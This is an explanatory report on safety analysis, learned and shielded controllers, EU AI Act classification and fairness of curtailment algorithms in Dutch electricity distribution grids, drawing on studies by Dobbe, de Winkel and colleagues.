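Seven experts from network companies and manufacturers carried out the HAZOP, which produced 42 lines of possible causes and consequences. The STPA produced 41 unsafe control actions, but the totals aren't directly comparable because the methods list different things. For abnormal gas temperature, all five causes in the HAZOP were component failures, such as a broken heat exchanger. STPA also drew attention to the possibility of someone changing the temperature settings remotely, without any component failing.

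The methods also differed on gas quality. The HAZOP left out the gas's nitrogen content and the odorant that makes leaks noticeable because they were not in the compressor's diagram. Sensors elsewhere in the network measured them. STPA identified the hazard that the operator might start the compressor when the gas did not meet the specifications. This could happen if a power cut disabled the quality sensor while biogas continued to flow. The compressor would then work normally and spread the gas through a larger network.

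Riemersma and colleagues recommend using both methods, since HAZOP examines component failures thoroughly and helps operators plan maintenance. They concede that different people carried out the two analyses, which weakens the comparison, but say the STPA analysts found additional hazards despite having less knowledge and fewer resources than the HAZOP team. The study does not show that STPA leads to fewer accidents. In a literature search on renewable energy, the researchers found 50 uses of component-based methods and one of a systemic method.

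*Towards Optimised Power Distribution* (Bulkmans, 2024), a master's thesis that Dobbe supervised, later applied system safety to power grids. It deals with a system safety framework for *digital twins*, software models of a physical system that operators keep up to date with data, and covers both their introduction and their use in optimising power grids. Three people from the consultancy Accenture sat on the thesis committee.

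### Building safety into the controller

Control engineers have developed methods to address many of these hazards. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes *safe reinforcement learning*, which trains a controller to achieve its goal while staying within limits. Karagiannopoulos, Aristidou and colleagues (2024), two of whom also worked on the 2020 safety paper, found that both supervised and reinforcement learning effectively reduced operating problems on a standard European low-voltage test grid.

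Training for safety does not always produce the safest controller. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a set of simulated tests for reinforcement learning, includes a distribution grid under unusually heavy load. With no control, voltages were outside their limits for an average of 0.93 time steps per test run. Two ordinary learned controllers reduced this to 0.23, while a version trained with an adjustable penalty for violations reduced it only to 0.83. *Droop control*, a simple feedback rule that changes an inverter's output in proportion to the voltage deviation, reduced it to 0.33.

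Under familiar conditions, all the methods in *PowerZooJax* had few or no violations. However, the voltage never rose above its nominal value in the tests, even with twice the solar capacity, so the results give no evidence about overvoltage from rooftop solar.

Another option is to correct dangerous actions during training. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026) reports that this reduced voltage violations but slightly increased energy losses. The paper presents this as evidence of safer training, which does not establish that the finished controller is safe on its own.

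A *runtime shield* instead checks each action while the controller is in use. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) describes a common form. If the learned controller proposes action $\pi(x)$ in state $x$, the shield selects

$$\tilde u = \arg\min_{u \in \mathcal{U}^s(x)} \lVert \pi(x) - u \rVert,$$

the closest action in the set $\mathcal{U}^s(x)$ of safe ones. Suppose the rule in the voltage example proposes to absorb only 0.3, which would give 1.062. With 1 as the voltage at the start of the cable, the shield raises the setting to 0.5 and the house stays at exactly 1.05. If the true voltage at the start is 1.02 and nobody has updated the shield, the house reaches 1.07. With the correct figure, no safe reactive setting exists within the inverter's capacity, so the shield must also be able to reduce solar output.

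In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) tested a safety shield on simulated transmission grids. The shield simulates each proposed action one step ahead and blocks any that would overload a line, usually leaving the grid as it is instead. Malik also tested a two-level design in which a learned policy chooses broad strategies and a shielded lower level carries them out.

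Malik ran 20 tests in which a power line failed on a small grid. An ordinary learned controller lasted about 50 of 200 time steps, and its peak line loading averaged 1.21 times the limit. With a shield it lasted 158 steps, but the peak still averaged 1.14 times the limit. The shielded two-level design completed all 200 steps with an average peak of 0.85 of the limit, and the shield intervened only once every four runs on average.

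Malik describes the shield as enforcing safety whatever the quality of the learned controller, but an average peak of 1.14 means that overloads occurred with the shield in place. Blocking a bad action does not relieve a line that is already overloaded. The results from a larger grid are less clear, because the ordinary controller completed all 200 steps there without a shield, with an average peak of 0.88, against 0.87 for the full design. The shield also used the simulator itself to predict the effects of each action, and Malik acknowledges that a real grid would require a fast and reliable substitute model.

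Engineers can also seek guarantees before they install a controller. *Certificate-based Synthesis of Coordinated Droop Control for Heterogeneous Radial Distribution Networks* (Pantazis and Chong, 2026) offers a way to do this for droop control, which, unlike the learned rules, responds to voltage. The method calculates how far voltages can deviate and uses the result to design a controller guaranteed to keep voltages and inverters within bounds for every disturbance in a specified range. Pantazis and Chong evaluated it on networks with five and 26 customers. The guarantee still depends on someone choosing a range wide enough to cover future changes.

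### What the organisation still has to do

Shields and certificates fit within system safety because they are ways to enforce safety constraints. Dobbe recommends combining learning with guarantees from control theory and with fail-safe mechanisms. Analysts can use STPA to identify a need for protection, but an inverter also requires a mechanism that acts within seconds.

Technical safeguards work best when engineers can state the hazard as a limit and predict it with an accurate model. Keeping that model accurate is partly an administrative task. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026) considers an automatic check on requests to let solar installations export more power. The check approves a request if the measurements look consistent and the predicted voltages stay below the limit by some margin. A digital twin built from the operator's records predicts the voltages, but the actual voltages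 depend on the cables and phase connections in the ground. Such records can have gaps, as Alliander's did for Rijsenhout.

Other hazards remain even with a perfect model. A shield can reduce a household's solar output to protect the grid, but the operator must decide whether the same households at the end of the cable should lose income every sunny day. Managers must also decide who may switch a safeguard off, who responds when it intervenes more often, and when a growing number of interventions means the street needs a new cable.

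Dobbe warns that system safety is hard to apply to AI systems because their flexibility makes it difficult to formulate good process models and control structures. He adds that the analysis may show that using AI is a bad idea. Every such analysis also imposes power relations, he argues, because someone decides which losses count, and he wants the people exposed to the hazards to take part in that decision.

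## AI at grid operators: risks, regulation and fairness

Dutch grid operators already have to decide whose electricity to hold back, because much of their network is full. *Grid congestion* means that the grid lacks the capacity to carry the electricity users want to draw or supply. The first signs came in 2018 with the output of solar parks in Drenthe and Groningen, according to the energy policy organisation RAP (2024). By early 2025, around 10,000 large users and 7,500 generation projects were waiting for a connection, as de Winkel, Lukszo and colleagues (2026) report in *The power of assumptions*. In May 2026, the government agency RVO still warned in *What is grid congestion* that new connections might go on a waiting list.

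Alliander, the operator that supplied the Rijsenhout data for Dobbe's thesis, had 6,000 parties waiting in June 2023 and 9,400 in March 2024. Some face a wait of seven to ten years, according to de Winkel, Lukszo and colleagues (2025) in *Adapting to limited grid capacity*. Operators expect to dig up one in three Dutch streets by 2050, but they lack technicians and space, and planning procedures are slow. Congestion has so far mainly affected the high- and medium-voltage grids, but de Winkel and colleagues expect it to reach the low-voltage grid too. Households already wait 40 to 70 weeks for a new connection.

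Since 2022, the Dutch regulator has allowed operators to manage congestion on a larger scale by asking customers to use or supply less at critical moments. Some contracts let the operator ask a day ahead, when it predicts an overload. Local markets handle adjustments at shorter notice, down to blocks of 15 minutes. A real-time link gives operators direct control over renewable installations above 1 megawatt. *Curtailment* is a forced reduction of the power that a solar or wind installation supplies. These measures make room for more customers on the existing cables, but a person or software has to choose whom to restrict.

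### The laboratory with Alliander

Alliander develops grid software with TU Delft and three other Dutch institutions in the AI for Energy Grids Lab in Nijmegen. ICAI's *AI for Energy Grids Lab* lists five research projects. Two continue subjects from Dobbe's thesis: state estimation with Bayesian statistics, and controllers that make decisions locally, in this case at substations. Two others concern faster planning calculations and the choice between laying new cables and paying customers for flexibility. The fifth is about using AI safely and fairly in grid operation. The partners test methods within Alliander's operating teams and turn research code into open-source software.

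Dobbe co-authored four publications on the lab's list, all with Eva de Winkel of TU Delft as first author. None proposes a new control method. One of them, *Relying on Artificial Intelligence in Electrical Distribution Grids*, appeared in the *Oxford Energy Forum* in May 2025. De Winkel, Betül Mamudi, Dobbe and Jochen Cremer wrote it for readers in energy policy. According to the summary in bne IntelliNews' *Artificial Intelligence and electricity* (2025), they expect AI to help with congestion and forecasting, but warn of safety and ethical risks in vital infrastructure. They set out governance questions and recommend safety frameworks to guide adoption.

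In the same issue, Sam Young warned that competing algorithms could together cause disruption when the grid is under stress. Irene Niet and Rinie van Est feared that large technology companies could gain too much control over energy systems and weaken democratic oversight.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre found that over 60% of European grid operators use AI in core grid operations and nearly 90% know of the EU's AI Act, according to ATA Insights' *How the EU AI Act is quietly reshaping electricity grids*. "Core operations" can include both software that forecasts demand and software that switches equipment, so the 60% figure doesn't show how many of these systems could cause an accident.

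### When grid software is high-risk

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. According to the Florence School of Regulation, these requirements include risk management, data governance, technical documentation and record keeping. Software for electricity supply is high-risk if its maker intends it as a *safety component* in the management and operation of that supply. The classification therefore depends on the software's function, not on whether a company runs critical infrastructure.

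The European Commission's guidance page *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples of software that is and isn't high-risk. Software that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns is high-risk. The Commission excludes demand forecasting because other systems handle the core safety functions. It also excludes software that checks photographs of newly installed meters. Software that warns the control room of an impending outage is excluded too, because the warning is only one precaution among several and the staff decide what to do.

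The line between high-risk and excluded systems is hard to draw in practice. The Commission's list of excluded systems includes anomaly detection whose results a human operator checks, which closely resembles the high-risk example. It also includes forecasts of grid imbalances. The Commission concedes that an error in these forecasts could affect grid stability, but excludes them on the grounds that they have no direct link to the potential harm.

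This emphasis on direct effects fits poorly with system safety, which treats staff who act on a wrong forecast as part of the system that fails. It also makes the status of Dobbe's inverter rules uncertain. The rules act on the grid without human intervention and help keep the voltage within limits, which suggests a safety function. But an operator could argue that the panels' automatic switch-off already provides the protection, and that the rules only reduce losses and make better use of the panels.

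Eurelectric (2025), the European electricity industry association, asked the Commission to limit the high-risk category to AI that directly affects safety components and to exclude "supportive or peripheral algorithms". It argued that a broad reading would have unintended consequences and add compliance work. The German engineering association VDE has asked for a technical definition of AI and a tighter classification of high-risk uses.

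The industry's argument is reasonable for software such as the meter check, where an error has little effect on safety. De Winkel, Mamudi, Dobbe and Cremer, by contrast, describe AI in distribution grids as high-risk and stress transparency, risk management and human oversight, according to the bne IntelliNews summary. The Commission's examples are closer to Eurelectric's position, since they leave much of the forecasting and decision support in grid operation outside the high-risk category.

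Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that an amending regulation of July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Technical standards and guidelines were still missing, and some countries had not set up their supervisory bodies. From December 2027, operators using high-risk systems will need qualified staff to supervise them and must report serious incidents. Operators must already promote their employees' understanding of AI, and existing energy law and technical safety requirements remain in force.

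The UK government, which is not bound by the Act, has put more emphasis on deployment. In a consultation on AI in the energy system, it seeks better forecasting, planning and coordination to make energy cleaner and more affordable, while acknowledging that AI brings risks that need managing.

The high-risk category for electricity concerns danger and disruption. An algorithm that curtails the same household every sunny afternoon is unfair but may endanger no one, and unfairness alone would not make the algorithm a safety component.

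### What people in the sector find unfair

For *Adapting to limited grid capacity*, de Winkel interviewed 16 people in the summer and autumn of 2023. Five worked at grid operators. The others included renewable energy developers, an energy supplier, researchers, the director of an energy community and a government consultant. De Winkel asked whether they saw any injustice in grid congestion or in the measures against it, and then, with colleagues, coded the transcripts and grouped the answers into 13 perceived injustices.

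All 16 interviewees objected to "first come, first served" as the rule for allocating scarce capacity. Some companies request more capacity than they need to secure a place in the queue, which smaller organisations can't afford to do. Many wanted priority for schools, police and other services of social value, and the regulator was then preparing such a scheme. Most also thought it unfair that operators protect the high reliability of existing connections while others have none, and one described a very reliable grid "only for the happy few that already have a grid connection".

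Others questioned whether the grid was as full as operators said. Operators use wide safety margins and have few measurements in the low-voltage grid, so some of the shortage might exist only in contracts and forecasts. The kind of state estimation that Dobbe and colleagues tested with Alliander could help settle such disputes if operators share the results.

Grid operators can pay customers to reduce their use or output, but often only a few customers at a particular location can relieve the congestion, and with so little competition they can demand a high price. Payments also tend to favour customers with large connections. Some interviewees worried that private software companies were developing congestion systems with public money without opening their data and algorithms, which could leave operators dependent on those companies.

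An employee of a grid operator described a substation that serves both a solar park and a wind park, and asked which one the operator should call on and when. Interviewees suggested taking turns, comparing carbon footprints or choosing whichever responds most reliably. They did not agree on a criterion but wanted operators to apply one openly and consistently.

De Winkel and colleagues present these answers as perceptions and do not claim that every complaint is justified. No one was interviewed as a household customer, only two participants were women, and everyone had at least a bachelor's degree. The answers show what troubled people who already knew the sector well, but not how common those views are or what a family would think if the operator switched off its panels.

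### Dividing a cut among three installations

Suppose three solar installations of 6, 4 and 2 kilowatts are running at full output and must together cut 3 kilowatts to avoid overloading a transformer. Any split of the cut protects the transformer equally well. Equal cuts take 1 kilowatt from each, which is 17% of the largest installation's capacity, 25% of the middle one's and 50% of the smallest one's. Proportional cuts take 25% from each, or 1.5, 1 and 0.5 kilowatts.

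Engineers often measure fairness with *Jain's index*, which comes from research on computer networks:

$$J = \frac{\left(\sum_n d_n\right)^2}{N \sum_n d_n^2},$$

where $d_n$ is the burden on participant $n$ and $N$ is the number of participants. The index is 1 when all burdens are equal. If $d_n$ is the cut in kilowatts, equal cuts score 1 and proportional cuts 0.86. If $d_n$ is the cut as a share of capacity, proportional cuts score 1 and equal cuts 0.82. The index cannot settle which division is fairer, because the answer depends on the burden that the engineer chose to measure.

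A voltage problem restricts the choice further. Suppose the installations are at three houses along one cable, with the largest nearest the substation and the smallest at the end. Each of the three stretches has a resistance of 0.1 ohm, and the operator has to curtail enough solar power to lower the voltage at the last house by 2.6 volts. Power from the first house flows back through one stretch, and power from the last house flows through all three. Cutting 1 kilowatt therefore lowers the voltage at the end by about 0.4 volts if the cut is at the first house, 0.9 at the second and 1.3 at the last.

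| Rule | Cut at first house (6 kW) | Cut at second house (4 kW) | Cut at last house (2 kW) | Total cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest total cut | 0 kW | 0 kW | 2 kW | 2 kW |
| Equal cuts | 1 kW | 1 kW | 1 kW | 3 kW |
| Proportional cuts | 1.8 kW | 1.2 kW | 0.6 kW | 3.6 kW |

Every option in the table solves the voltage problem. An algorithm that minimises the total loss of solar power switches off the last house's panels completely and does not curtail its neighbours. Compared with that minimum, sharing the burden equally wastes 50% more energy and sharing it proportionally wastes 80% more. The last house is also the first to reach 253 volts, so without any algorithm the automatic switch-off would tend to affect the same owner. In *A Review of Fairness Conceptualizations in Electrical Distribution Grid Congestion Management*, De Winkel, Lukszo and colleagues (2024) cite earlier findings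 that curtailment for voltage control can favour customers near a substation.

### The assumptions behind fair algorithms

*Distributive justice* is the fair division of benefits and burdens among people. To find out how engineers build ideas about it into their algorithms, de Winkel and colleagues searched two databases in May 2024 for papers on fairness and congestion in distribution grids. They found 261 results, or 197 without duplicates. They kept 82 papers after reading the abstracts and 52 after reading the full texts.

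In their 2026 review of these papers, they distinguish two groups of assumptions. *Scope assumptions* determine what counts as a question of justice: which burdens and benefits matter, for whom, over what area and over what period. The example of the three houses contains all of these. It counts kilowatts but not compensation, and covers only people with solar panels, on one cable at one moment.

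Most of the reviewed papers have a similarly narrow scope. They usually compare customers of one neighbourhood substation, and only three look at an area the size of a small town or large urban district. Only two consider both consumers and producers. Only eleven take account of what happened to a customer earlier, although a small cut adds up to a considerable loss if the same household bears it every time.

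The choice of burden can even reverse the result. De Winkel and colleagues imagine two households that normally use 50 and 100 kilowatt-hours and must together use 20 less. If they share the reduction equally, they are left with 40 and 90. If they instead share the remaining supply equally, each may use 65, so the smaller user loses nothing and the larger one gives up 35.

*Design assumptions* concern how engineers translate the question into a working algorithm. They include the rule for dividing the burden, the grid limits that the algorithm considers, the available data and the measure of success. Proportional rules were the most common, appearing in 38 papers, but de Winkel and colleagues counted 18 quantities that could set each customer's share, such as current output or the number of past requests. Fourteen papers used equal division. Only three tried to minimise the largest burden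 on any one customer.

Only six papers addressed voltage limits, overloaded cables and overloaded transformers together. If separate algorithms handle these problems, each may divide its own cuts evenly enough while they all select the same households. Only six papers used forecasts, although operators often have to make requests in advance. When they do, a customer may lose income because of congestion that never occurs.

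The papers rarely explained their choice of rule or measure. Carvalho and colleagues, for example, assessed an algorithm using the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality. They suggested that a value of 0.45 might be socially acceptable because it was comparable to inequality in the United States. De Winkel and colleagues object that this assumes both that the measure suits the problem and that American inequality is a just standard.

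They propose that policymakers decide which injustices an algorithm should prevent, and that engineers then check whether their design does so. Engineers would then not have to make a political decision for which they lack both the mandate and the information. The proposal also requires policymakers to give clear guidance, which the people interviewed in 2023 said was missing.

The review covers published proposals, not the software that operators use. De Winkel and colleagues had to interpret assumptions that the papers left unstated. They looked only for assumptions that varied between papers, so they could have missed one that the whole field shares. None of the reviewed papers came from authors at African institutions, and few came from Asia or Latin America.

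### Households with and without solar panels

*Group fairness in power systems computation* (2026) examines one of the gaps in that literature with a simulation that compares households with and without rooftop solar. De Winkel, Verdaasdonk and colleagues, who include Dobbe and Werner van Westering of Alliander, used consumption and solar data from 2019 and a 55-point model based on the grid of a neighbourhood in Heeten, in the east of the Netherlands.

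The simulated operator could curtail solar output or reduce a household's consumption, but not below 1 kilowatt. The researchers compared three goals: minimising the total intervention, making cuts proportional, and minimising the largest cut to any household. They then applied *demographic parity*, a test from algorithmic fairness research for whether two groups have the same chance of a favourable outcome. A household had a favourable outcome if it was interrupted little compared with the others, or if it received high compensation.

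The two goals meant to be fair favored households with solar. Minimizing total intervention came closest to parity, slightly favoring households without solar. On Jain's index, the ranking was reversed. For the electricity that households had to do without, minimizing total intervention scored 0.08 and minimizing the maximum cut scored 0.20. The index measures how evenly a burden is spread over all households, so it can't be used to tell which group fares better.

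The compensation rate explains much of the gap. The simulated operator paid owners €0.30 for each curtailed kilowatt-hour, but they would have earned only €0.10 by supplying it to the grid, so they profited from curtailment. When de Winkel and colleagues lowered the compensation to €0.10, minimising total intervention produced parity and the other two goals came closer to it. They point out that cheap curtailment could tempt operators to use it more than necessary, and suggest that operators be required to report each case and the grid conditions that caused it.

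Cable length also affected the results, so no single rule was the fairest on every version of the grid. With short cables, there were no voltage violations and the differences between the groups nearly disappeared. With long cables, the rule that minimized the largest cut came closest to parity.

Dutch operators would probably have to intervene less often at present than in the simulation. The researchers deliberately set a low transformer limit and allowed the voltage to deviate by only 5%, half the margin in the Dutch rules. The baseline year had 3,804 voltage violations, whereas the 2025 measurements in the Dutch low-voltage grid showed none of this kind. The version with short cables may be closer to current conditions. The results also depend on what counts as favourable. De Winkel and colleagues set the threshold at the 75th percentile, and found larger gaps at the 50th and smaller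 ones at the 90th.

### Treating unfairness as a system problem

If compensation and cable length affect fairness as much as the algorithm does, correcting the algorithm alone will often fail. In *Towards a system-theoretic approach to algorithmic (un)fairness*, De Winkel, Kernahan and Dobbe (2025) criticise most research on algorithmic fairness for treating fairness as a fixed property to build into a design. They draw on system safety and use grid congestion as their case. They identify three challenges for an operator: anticipating which outcomes would be unacceptably unfair, finding the factors that contribute to them, and deciding which interventions could prevent them and who is responsible for each.

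For the house at the end of the cable, the unacceptable outcome might be losing all its solar output on most sunny days. Contributing factors would include the goal of minimising total curtailment, the resistance of the cable, the voltage setting at the substation and the lack of compensation. An engineer could change the goal, a planner could replace the cable and the regulator could require payment. Someone would also have to record how much each house loses over a year, because no single decision by the algorithm would look alarming.

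The comparison with safety is imperfect because, as de Winkel and colleagues note, new fields lack established norms of fairness. Engineers know that 253 volts is too high, but there is no similar limit on the share of a street's curtailment that one household should bear. The simulation study suggests a partial remedy, in which operators would monitor differences between groups, such as homes near the substation and homes at the end of the line, and regulators could set the largest acceptable difference.
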